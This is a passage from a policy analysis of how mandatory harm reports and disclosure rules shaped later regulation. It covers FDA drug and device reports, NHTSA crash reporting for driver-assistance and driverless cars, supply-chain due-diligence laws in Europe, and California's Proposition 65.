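Reports of harm are the most common source of evidence when the FDA changes the safety information on a drug's label. Lester and colleagues (2013) found that reports contributed to 52 per cent of the changes made in 2010, while clinical trials contributed to 16 per cent. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* cites a review which found that about two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, including withdrawals and its most prominent warnings, relied on reports.

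Most drug withdrawals are also based on reports. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers withdrawals worldwide between 1953 and 2013, 72 per cent of which were supported by anecdotal reports. But the first withdrawal typically came six years after the first report of a reaction. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), by the same researchers, examines 95 drugs that countries withdrew after deaths. In 47 per cent of those cases, more than two years passed between the first report of a death and the withdrawal, and the delays had not shortened over sixty years.

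Every quarter, the FDA publishes a list of potential signals from its drug reports. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) followed up 603 signals that it posted between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved about 70 per cent of them, and nearly 80 per cent of the resolved signals led to action, almost always a label change. A high figure is expected because the FDA lists only signals that its staff consider worth investigating. For signals from 2014 and 2015, the researchers found supporting published studies for fewer than a third of the resulting actions.

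The remaining actions may still have been right. A label change is much less disruptive than a withdrawal, so the FDA can reasonably make one on weaker evidence. But the citation test is hard to apply here because, as *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* points out, nobody documents how FDA panels combine different kinds of evidence when deciding on a label.

European experience suggests that regulators give more weight to reports when other evidence agrees with them. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* found that a signal was more likely to lead to a change in a drug's official information if several types of source supported it or if there was a plausible biological mechanism. Regulators were also more likely to act if the harm was serious or the drug was no more than five years old. *Characteristics of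 drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* (Montané and Santesmases, 2023) found that about a third of alerts restricted a drug's use and that withdrawals were rare.

### A vaccine, a surgical mesh and a painkiller

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Eleven of the infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination. The CDC calculated that, among infants given about 1.5 million doses, 14 to 16 would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance alone.

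Officials knew that doctors report only some cases, and intussusception had been slightly more common among vaccinated infants in the trials before licensing. So although the reports alone gave no reason for alarm, on 16 July the CDC recommended postponing vaccination while it investigated. Researchers in 19 states compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not, and found that the risk was more than 20 times as high from three to fourteen days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

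The companies behind the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants, partly to rule out a similar risk. So the RotaShield reports probably raised the standard of evidence for later vaccines, in addition to getting RotaShield withdrawn.

The FDA took much longer to act on transvaginal mesh, synthetic netting that surgeons implanted through the vagina to support pelvic organs that had slipped out of place. The agency had allowed companies to sell it for this purpose since 2002, without new clinical trials, because it resembled products already on the market. In October 2008 the FDA told doctors that it had received more than 1,000 reports of complications from mesh operations in three years, but it called complications rare. After 2,874 more reports and a review of published research, it announced in July 2011 that serious complications were not rare when surgeons used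 mesh to support slipped organs.

The reports couldn't show whether women with mesh did worse than women who had ordinary surgery, so in 2012 the FDA began ordering manufacturers to compare the two. In January 2016 it moved the mesh into its highest risk class, which required manufacturers to prove it was safe and effective. In April 2019 it ordered the last two companies to stop selling the mesh for this use because they had not proved this.

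This was a stricter rule, and reports of harm helped to start the process that led to it, but the FDA issued the final order because trial evidence was missing, not because of the number of reports. By then, women had also filed tens of thousands of lawsuits, and Australia and the United Kingdom had already restricted the operation, so the FDA might eventually have acted against the mesh even with a poorer reporting system.

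Reports did much less to establish that Vioxx, a painkiller Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among the older people who took it, so a doctor whose 70-year-old patient had one had little reason to suspect a painkiller. A bowel blockage in a recently vaccinated infant was more likely to attract attention.

In 2000 a clinical trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo. Forty-six of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on the placebo, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

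In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and follow-up studies, and told it to build the system that became Sentinel. So the weakness of the reports helped to produce a stronger law. But health records such as Sentinel's have not replaced reports for finding new problems. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9 per cent of which rested on epidemiological data. Most of those epidemiological studies assessed a problem first noticed elsewhere. Three recent FDA trials of signal detection in Sentinel found nothing the agency classed as a new signal.

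### What the databases miss

Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries to estimate how many adverse drug reactions go unreported. The median share unreported was 94 per cent, and it was still 85 per cent in studies of specific serious reactions. A small change in people's willingness to report can therefore greatly change the number of reports. If a news story raises the reported share from 6 to 12 per cent, the number of reports doubles even if the number of reactions stays the same.

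Reporting of device problems was even worse. Manufacturers had been required to report them since 1984, but they couldn't report problems that hospitals never mentioned to them. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported.

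Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which made hospitals and nursing homes report harm too. This fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint that legislators respond to a failed disclosure law with more disclosure. But the Act also gave the FDA power to order recalls of dangerous devices, so the failure of reporting also led to a stricter rule.

Some reports about medical devices reached the FDA but not the public. From the late 1990s, the agency let certain manufacturers report well-known problems in bulk summaries, which it left out of its public database. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For 2016, the public database held fewer than 100 reports about surgical staplers, while the FDA's hidden database held nearly 10,000.

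The FDA ended the programme that year and released the old data. Within two months of the article, it also proposed stricter controls on staplers for use inside the body, and it adopted them in 2021. The agency had held the stapler reports for years without proposing such a rule, which suggests that publicity helped. However, its staff may already have been working on the problem.

### Crash reports for automated driving

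The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began requiring crash reports for automated driving in June 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver, while an automated driving system is designed to do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Named companies must report a crash if the technology was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash was serious enough, for example if it killed someone, caused an injury that needed hospital treatment or involved hitting a pedestrian.

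Carmakers already sent NHTSA early-warning reports under the TREAD Act. But according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these reports arrived only every three months, depended on someone claiming that the vehicle was defective, and didn't identify cars with automated driving.

The new reports contributed to a large recall. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles. By August 2023 investigators had reviewed 956 crashes. According to NHTSA, they studied 446 in detail, using sources such as onboard video and data logs, and gathered reports of the other 510 through the order. They set aside about half of the 956 because there was too little data, Autopilot was not in use, or another driver was at fault.

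In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, writing in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". In its closing summary, NHTSA counted 13 fatal crashes that killed 14 people. The recall depended only partly on NHTSA's crash-reporting order, because the detailed analysis included crashes from as early as 2018 and NHTSA already had the power to demand data and pursue recalls.

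Crash reports also helped NHTSA check the remedy. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* describes how Tesla reported 20 crashes after sending out the new software, which led the agency to ask whether the recall had worked.

But the reports can't show which company's cars are safest, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. By August 2025 Tesla accounted for 2,308 of more than 2,600 driver-assistance crashes, according to Heise's *US authority investigates*. It also had more cars with driver assistance on American roads than any other company.

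Companies also differ in how many crashes they hear about. Suppose two carmakers' fleets drive the same total distance and each fleet has 100 reportable crashes. One company's cars send it data automatically, so it learns of 90. The other relies on owners to call and learns of 10. The first would appear nine times as dangerous, and could make itself look safer by collecting less data.

Some companies have filed incomplete or late reports, which fits the incentive to conceal harm. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection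 problem that it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

Even complete reports may tell the public little. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla redacted. NHTSA's crash-reporting order lets companies ask the agency to withhold their written account of a crash from the public, but the agency can still read it.

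### What happened to the order

In late 2024 Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the crash-reporting order because it required "excessive" data collection. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* says that NHTSA had by then used the data to investigate crashes involving six companies. The new administration kept the order but made it less demanding.

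Since June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has given companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. They can also leave out some automated-driving crashes with no more than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA argued that the one-day deadline had burdened companies without helping investigators, who often didn't follow up for several days.

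The agency had planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. In 2026 it instead sought approval to keep collecting reports under the order for three more years. After receiving 14 comments, it left the requirements unchanged and estimated that companies would file 9,574 reports a year, including updates.

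Stricter rules on driving itself may follow. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) recounts that NHTSA also warned developers that month about a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had blocked ambulances or firefighters. Such incidents need not involve a crash, so the order would often not have required firms to report them.

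NHTSA is also helping to fund a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first national performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). This suggests that five years of crash reports didn't provide enough data to write those standards. Crash reports may show that cars fail to stop for fire engines, but they don't provide a repeatable test of whether a new model will stop.

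The agency was relaxing other requirements at the same time. It exempted Zoox's robotaxis from parts of eight safety standards and withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports.

### What made the reports usable

Regulators did better when people other than the manufacturer could report. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked Tesla towards its owner, Tesla had reported no crashes involving it under the order, according to the car news site Electrek. The agency had learned of them from an owner and the press. In October 2025 it began investigating whether Teslas in "full self-driving" mode broke traffic laws, after collecting 58 reports of incidents such as running red lights. Ott (2026), in *Tesla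 granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, notes that only some of these cars hit other vehicles, so a company that reported only crashes would have left out the rest.

The speed of follow-up studies also mattered. The CDC had early results on RotaShield about three months after it recommended a pause. For transvaginal mesh, the first orders for comparative studies came more than three years after the first public notice, and surgeons kept implanting the mesh in the meantime.

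The agencies could also act without waiting for a new law. The CDC could change its vaccine advice in days, the FDA could reclassify the mesh, and NHTSA could press Tesla for a recall because American law already required carmakers to fix safety defects. When the FDA needed new powers after Vioxx, Congress took three years to grant them. Action on AI incident reports could face a similar delay if the office that receives them cannot order changes to a model.

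## From supply-chain statements to due diligence duties, and the retreat

The first supply-chain laws required companies only to describe what they were doing about abuses such as forced labour. Later laws imposed a due diligence duty, which requires a company to look for abuses and act on what it finds. The duty to look matters because a clothing company may never hear about forced labour on a cotton farm four suppliers away, whereas a drug company usually learns about a harmed patient through a complaint.

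California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 applies to retailers and manufacturers with worldwide receipts above $100 million. They must say on their websites whether, and to what extent, they do five things, such as auditing suppliers and training staff. The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement of what they have done to prevent slavery, or to say that they have done nothing. Australia passed a similar law in 2018, with a longer list of required topics but no fines.

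The American conflict minerals rule, which Congress ordered in 2010, is somewhat more demanding. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo made money from mines, so listed companies must report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products may have come from there or from neighbouring countries. If a company has reason to think the minerals may have come from these countries, it must investigate and describe its investigation, but it may keep buying them.

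France passed the first broad due diligence law in 2017. It requires the largest companies to write and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers, and people who suffer harm can sue. Germany followed in 2021 with a law that requires companies to check their supply chains for human rights and environmental risks, set up a complaints system and respond to violations (van Rinsum, 2026, *Reformpaket der Koalition*). The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024, which member states had to turn into national law.

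A British retailer that has never checked conditions in the factories that sew its shirts can comply with the Modern Slavery Act by saying so. The German law would require the retailer to assess the factories and try to end any forced labour it found.

### What the statements contained

*Mandated Social Disclosure* (Birkey, Guidry and colleagues, 2016) studied 105 retailers under California's Act. Most complied, but their disclosures seemed more symbolic than substantive. The retailers' share prices had fallen when the legislature passed the Act, especially for larger companies and those with riskier supply chains. Investors apparently expected the Act to cost these companies money, even though it didn't require them to change how they bought their goods.

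Compliance was worse in the UK. An independent review commissioned by the government estimated in 2019 that about 40 per cent of eligible companies were not complying at all. The government could ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but campaigners found that it had not done so in the first five years.

Human rights groups and academics read 102 early statements that companies published under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. They reported in 2022 that 77 per cent of the companies had failed to cover everything the law required and 52 per cent had missed an obvious risk. The researchers chose industries with well-known risks, such as rubber gloves from Malaysia, so these rates may not apply to other companies. An official review in 2023 found no hard evidence that the Act had meaningfully changed the lives of people in modern slavery. It recommended fines and a duty to carry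 out due diligence.

Congress's investigators estimated that 67 per cent of the companies that filed the first conflict minerals reports, in 2014, could not determine where their minerals came from. Officials could learn little from such reports about which mines financed armed groups, but the reports did show how little companies knew about their own suppliers.

*Steering CSR Through Home State Regulation* (LeBaron and Rühmkorf, 2017) compared the Modern Slavery Act with the UK Bribery Act of 2010. Under the Bribery Act, a company commits a crime if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. It found that companies had made deeper changes in response to the Bribery Act than to the Modern Slavery Act. Their policies for suppliers tended to strictly prohibit bribery but use vaguer language about labour standards.

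This comparison covers one country and largely the same companies, so it is better evidence than a comparison of two countries. However, the Bribery Act had been in force since 2011, while companies had published their first slavery statements only in 2016. Bribery is also easier for a company to control, because its own staff or agents usually pay the bribe.

### Evidence that suppliers improved

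Studies of statements can't show whether factories and farms changed. The accounting scholar Guoman She examined this question in a 2022 paper on California's Act. According to HKU Business School's page *Guoman She*, companies subject to the Act increased their due diligence, and their suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effects were stronger where campaign groups and socially conscious shareholders put more pressure on companies. Boston College's *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, a research brief that appears to describe the same study, reports a sample of 1,500 firms and nearly 10,000 firm-years between 2005 and 2016.

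These results don't necessarily contradict those of Birkey and colleagues. A company may publish a bland paragraph and still start auditing its suppliers, because someone had to find out what the company was doing before they could write it. Campaigners can also use a bland statement to embarrass a company. But if the Act's effect depends on outside pressure, it probably did less for workers whose employers supply companies that campaigners ignore.

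The conflict minerals rule had mixed effects in Congo. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024) found that conflict decreased in eastern territories where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, but increased where gold mines were common. Gold is easier to smuggle because a small amount is worth a lot, so armed groups may have turned to it as the other minerals became harder to sell, shifting some of the violence to gold-mining areas.

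### How Germany tied a survey to a law

In 2016, the German government adopted a voluntary plan to put United Nations principles on business and human rights into practice. Monitoring showed that only a small share of companies met the plan's requirements, according to *Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz und EU-Lieferkettenrichtlinie*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025). The government then drafted a law to make the main requirements compulsory.

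The government had set a target that at least half of German companies with more than 500 employees would meet the requirements by 2020. In 2018 the governing parties promised to legislate if the review showed that voluntary action was not enough. Of the 455 companies that gave usable answers to the final survey, only 13 to 17 per cent met the requirements.

Companies described their own practices and had a reason to exaggerate, because they knew that a bad result could lead to a law. Those that didn't answer were probably doing no better. Both problems suggest that the true share was even lower. But the survey's standard was demanding, because the plan had five main elements and a company could fail by neglecting one. If 80 per cent of companies met each element, and did so independently, only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, would meet all five. Still, the survey found that only another 10 to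 12 per cent were close to passing, so even a more generous count would have stayed below 30 per cent.

Before they knew the survey's figures, the German parties had publicly committed to act, which made the survey more useful. Business representatives still objected to the bill's paperwork and vague terms at a parliamentary hearing in May 2021, but the Bundestag passed it the following month.

The EU relied on similar evidence. Lise Smit and colleagues surveyed businesses for a European Commission study published in 2020. Just over a third of the 334 businesses that replied said they carried out due diligence on all their human rights and environmental effects, and only 16 per cent covered their whole supply chain. Businesses chose whether to take part, so those with a good record were probably overrepresented. When the Commission proposed the directive in February 2022, it argued that voluntary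 measures had not produced improvement across industries. It also warned that different national laws could put some companies at a disadvantage.

### Whether the statements led to the duties

California, the UK and Australia required statements on slavery, while France, Germany and the EU imposed due diligence duties. The legislators who imposed duties were therefore mostly not the ones who had tried statements, even though the order of the laws suggests that legislators tried disclosure, saw it fail and moved on to duties.

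France passed its due diligence law after the UK passed the Modern Slavery Act, but French politicians had introduced the first version of the bill in 2013, two years before the Act, so British statements could not have prompted it. A more likely cause is the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh in April 2013, which killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom had sewn clothes for European brands. Evidence from the UK could have influenced the German law and the EU directive, which came later.

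By the citation test, Germany and the Commission relied mostly on evidence other than companies' mandatory disclosures. Germany used the survey of its voluntary plan, and the Commission used evidence on voluntary measures and existing national laws. Both needed facts about what companies were doing, but they got many of them by commissioning studies, much as Congress did with the investment trusts in the 1930s.

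There is also little sign that the content of the duties depended on the statements. The UN principles had already described human rights due diligence in 2011, including identifying risks, acting on them and checking the results. A legislator could have written most of the German law from that description without reading any company's statement.

Comparing countries is difficult because France and Germany, which imposed due diligence duties, also had some disclosure requirements. A 2014 EU directive required large companies to report on human rights, among other topics, and Rühmkorf compares Germany's version of it with the French law and the two British ones. But every EU member had to adopt the directive, and most did not follow it with a due diligence law.

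The conflict minerals rule had a clearer successor. In 2017 the EU adopted a regulation that has required importers of the same four minerals to carry out due diligence since 2021. European officials had seen how the American rule worked and chose to regulate importers directly. They seem to have drawn more on the rule's choice of problem and list of minerals than on any figures in the companies' reports.

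The United States also adopted a stricter rule in 2021, when Congress barred goods from China's Xinjiang region unless the importer could show that no forced labour went into them. Public evidence of forced labour there came mainly from researchers, journalists and former detainees. A company's general statement about its audits would have added little, especially since independent auditors could hardly work in the region.

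### The EU cuts its directive

The EU began to retreat before any company had to comply with its directive. In April 2025 it postponed the deadlines by a year. The Commission's reasons included higher energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, trade tensions and the different approach of other large economies. The Commission had also proposed a second law, Omnibus I, to cut the requirements themselves.

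According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the European Parliament approved the directive on 16 December 2025 and the member states approved it on 24 February 2026. The changes took effect on 18 March.

| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | At least 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover |
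| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| First duties for companies | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rules | Left to each country |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |

The law firm Eubelius reports the thresholds and the new dates. CSR in Deutschland, a German government information site, adds that the EU capped maximum fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover and will later review whether to cover more companies. Under the original timetable, companies with more than 5,000 employees were due to comply first, so the EU kept the duties only for roughly that group and gave it two more years.

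The Commission argued for these cuts on grounds of cost and competitiveness. The directive had produced no results it could cite. Some critics pointed to the German law. iwd, a publication of a business-funded research institute in Cologne, reported that German imports of goods from developing countries fell by 22 per cent in 2023, the law's first year. Companies may have stopped buying from places where they couldn't easily check suppliers, which would hurt some of the workers the law was meant to protect. But Germany's total imports also fell by about a tenth that year, partly because energy became cheaper, so the law can't explain the whole decline.

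### Germany stops asking for reports

The German law required companies to report each year on how they met their duties. In September 2025 the government proposed to abolish this reporting requirement, retroactively to January 2023, while keeping the duties. Its bill to parliament, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), would also limit fines to serious breaches, such as failing to prevent or remedy a human rights abuse.

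According to the bill, dropping the reports would save companies €4.1 million a year. About 5,200 companies had to report, including nearly 3,000 foreign ones with only a branch in Germany, so the average saving is roughly €800 per company. For a German company with high risks, the government assumed that reporting takes 30 hours. These reporting costs are small for companies with at least 1,000 employees, but they exclude the much larger cost of the due diligence itself.

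KPMG Law's *Supply Chain Act* (2025) predicted that the change would have little practical effect. Companies would still have to keep internal records of their due diligence, and the enforcement agency could still investigate. But the public would no longer see an account of what each company had done. The bill would also end the agency's published analysis of the reports, which could have shown legislators where the law was working.

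Officials eased enforcement without waiting for parliament. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) reports that the economics ministry told the agency in September 2025 to pursue only serious violations. In November the agency switched off the online form that companies used to submit reports. The Bundestag debated the bill in January 2026. Industrial Production's *Supply Chain Act* reports that 17 business associations called for suspending the law for companies outside the EU's new limits.

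In July 2026 the governing parties agreed to adopt the reduced EU rules without additions. Van Rinsum's headline called the result a law for 150 companies. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that by August the Bundestag had still not voted on the earlier bill, so the 2021 law remained in force. But only 38 people in the agency were checking supply chains, though its supply-chain department was supposed to have 101 posts. The Bundestag appears not to have voted by the start of December either.

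Campaigners may be able to limit the cuts. In *Implementation of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a legal memorandum for the campaign alliance Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, Grabosch (2026) argues that European and international law restrict how far Germany can weaken its existing protections, and that courts could find Omnibus I itself partly unlawful. The alliance wants Germany to adopt the reduced directive, which it thinks would repair some gaps in the German law, while keeping at least the current level of protection.

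### How far the retreat goes

Other countries have begun to copy the EU's scaled-back rules. On 25 November 2026 the Swiss government proposed its own due diligence law, which would cover between 30 and 60 companies, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat kommt bei Konzernverantwortung der Wirtschaft entgegen*. The thresholds are 5,000 full-time jobs and 1.5 billion francs in turnover, almost the same as the EU's. The law would still be stricter than Switzerland's previous rules. The government proposed it partly in response to a popular initiative that demands more, including climate duties.

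Disclosure requirements are shrinking as well. The Swiss proposal would halve the number of companies that must publish sustainability reports, to about 110. Omnibus I also reduced the number of companies subject to the EU's sustainability reporting directive. Deutscher Bundestag's *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive* (2026) records opposition questions on 1 December about why Germany had not yet turned that directive into national law. Governments that are cutting due diligence duties to save companies money have the same reason to cut reporting requirements, so disclosure rules will not necessarily survive when those duties are cut.

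Some stricter rules have survived. In October 2026 the Bundestag debated a bill to enforce EU deforestation rules on products such as cocoa, coffee and soya. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Neuregelung des Rechts über entwaldungsfreie Produkte debattiert* (2026), companies would have to assess their suppliers and could not sell products from land deforested after 2020. Deliberate violations could bring up to five years in prison. The EU had postponed these rules too, but a ban on products from specific land gives officials something more definite to check than a general duty to respect human rights.

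### A learning process or lost years

Alice Evans, a social scientist who studied the French law, argued in 2020 that campaigners can fall into a "despondency trap", in which they don't fight for binding duties because they have never seen a government adopt one and assume it is impossible. The French law showed them it was possible and encouraged campaigns in other countries. On this account, legislators and campaigners learned more from a successful duty in France than from weak statements in California or the UK.

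Other researchers think disclosure delayed stronger law by crowding it out. In a 2019 article on the politics of the Modern Slavery Act, LeBaron and Rühmkorf argued that business groups had promoted voluntary reporting and helped to keep out binding labour standards. If a due diligence duty was possible in 2015, overseas workers in British supply chains have gone without its protection for more than a decade.

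A due diligence duty was probably not possible at that point. The British government had at first left supply chains out of its bill and added the reporting requirement only under pressure, and no country had yet adopted a broad due diligence law for it to copy. The argument that time was lost is stronger for the years after 2019, because by then France had such a law and the UK's own review had documented the weakness of the statements. A House of Lords committee recommended compulsory due diligence in 2024, a year after the Australian review had done so. Neither government introduced a bill for it within a year.

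## Proposition 65: warnings, lawsuits and reformulated products

California's Proposition 65, which nearly two-thirds of voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone can sue over a missing warning and receive a share of any penalty, whereas only the British government can take a company to court under the Modern Slavery Act.

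### From the list to a lawsuit

California keeps a list of harmful chemicals, which had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. A year after the state lists a chemical, businesses with at least ten employees must warn about exposures above a threshold. For a carcinogen, the threshold is the amount that would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed to it throughout their lives. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it is one-thousandth of the dose at which scientists see no effect. If that dose is 500 micrograms a day, businesses must warn about exposures above 0.5 micrograms a day.

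The company has to prove that exposure is below the threshold, whereas under federal law, as Wagner described it, the EPA needs evidence of harm before it can act. The state has published "safe harbour" levels for more than 300 chemicals, and experts argue about the rest in court. DeMuro (2025), in *What does California’s new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65*, reports that the new head of the state agency responsible for the list hopes to set more levels.

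Even when a level has been published, people can disagree about whether a product exceeds it. Suppose the level for a metal is 4 micrograms a day, and a serving of mussels contains 14. Someone who eats one serving a week gets 14 micrograms on that day but an average of 2 a day. Dozens of current lawsuits over cadmium in food depend on whether companies may use the average.

A private enforcer must give the company and public prosecutors 60 days' notice and a certificate that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence. If no prosecutor takes up the case, the enforcer can sue. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. The enforcer keeps a quarter, the state gets the rest, and the company may also have to pay the enforcer's legal fees. Enforcers argue that every exposure without a warning is a separate violation. On that reading, a company that sold 10,000 unlabelled necklaces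 could owe up to $25 million, though most cases settle for far less.

*The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) follows one Proposition 65 case. In December 2003 the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group that buys and tests products, sent a notice to Target and other retailers about lead in jewellery. The attorney general and two non-profit groups sued several retailers in 2004. In 2006 more than 100 companies accepted a court-approved settlement that required them to reduce the lead rather than sell the jewellery with a warning. More than 120 others later joined, which protected them from further Proposition 65 lawsuits over the same problem.

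Private enforcers sent over 2,600 notices in roughly the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (*Proposition 65 in 2026*, 2026). The testing company Bureau Veritas counted 297 settlements and judgments over lead in the third quarter of 2025 (*CA Proposition 65*, 2025). Food and dietary supplements accounted for 56 per cent of all settlements and judgments that quarter.

The attorney general still uses settlements that other companies can join. Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026) describes one with a seafood company. Other firms had until 23 March 2026 to ask to join, and would then negotiate their penalties, legal fees and any payments to private enforcers.

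Critics call the enforcers "bounty hunters" and say that many sue over trivial exposures. California State Assembly bill *AB 2577* (2026) would allow a court to approve a private settlement only if it provided a public benefit and was in the public interest.

### Whether exposure fell

Settlements have changed products. Companies agreed to reduce lead in taps, hair dye and calcium supplements, and arsenic in wooden playground equipment. Grocery chains agreed to limit how long their diesel lorries idled. However, companies rarely have to publish what they did after a settlement, so the total effect is hard to measure.

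The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare California with the rest of the country from 1986 to 1996. Reported emissions of chemicals on the Proposition 65 list fell considerably more in California than nationally, but those of other chemicals did not. This suggests the list had an effect, since a general decline in Californian industry would have affected both groups of chemicals. But plants reported their own figures, and David Roe, who published the comparison, was Proposition 65's main author.

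A later study measured chemicals in people's bodies. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, used blood and urine samples from a federal health survey that tests about 5,000 people a year. They examined 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. For the 11 that California listed during those years, they compared the change among Californians with the change among other Americans:

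extra change in California = (California after − California before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

Levels of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and can linings, fell by roughly 33 per cent in California and 39 per cent elsewhere (−0.4 and −0.5 on the logarithmic scale used for the comparison). The difference could easily have been due to chance. The average change among Californians did not differ significantly from that elsewhere for any of the 11 chemicals.

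The researchers argue that companies reformulate products for the whole country, so the law protects people in other states too. This is plausible, and manufacturers have said the same in interviews. But the result would look the same if the law had no effect. Levels fell for 14 of the 22 chemicals California had listed by 2016, and for 11 of the 15 it had not listed. The survey mostly covers chemicals that already worry health officials, so companies had other reasons to stop using them.

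The researchers wrote that, for all but a few chemicals, limited data made it difficult to tell whether Proposition 65 had caused the trends. Silent Spring Institute was less cautious in its press release, *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024), which said that, according to the study, the law works.

The study also found signs that companies had replaced listed chemicals with similar unlisted ones. Median BPA levels fell by 15 per cent between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, while levels of bisphenol S (BPS), a common substitute, rose by 20 per cent. California has since listed BPS, which accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025, according to LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026). The state is now considering whether to list a broader group of bisphenols, which would make such substitution harder.

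Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues, also from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, conducted 32 interviews with large manufacturers and retailers, according to Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows*. Scientific American reports that they found the law had caused many companies to reduce or remove listed ingredients. In a statement quoted in The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds*, Ohayon said the warning requirements may affect companies more than consumers.

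The interviews help explain why a company might change a product before anyone sues. But the sample included leading green cleaning brands, which probably care more than most about toxic ingredients. The companies also had a reason to describe themselves favourably, and because they were anonymous, outsiders can't check their accounts against their products.

### Why the warnings are everywhere

Proposition 65 sets no penalty for an unnecessary warning, so a company that doesn't know whether it needs one often has good reason to print it anyway. Suppose a toolmaker estimates a 5 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $60,000 to settle, an expected cost of $3,000. If testing the product costs $4,000 and adding a warning costs $500, the warning is the cheapest choice, even if the tool is probably harmless.

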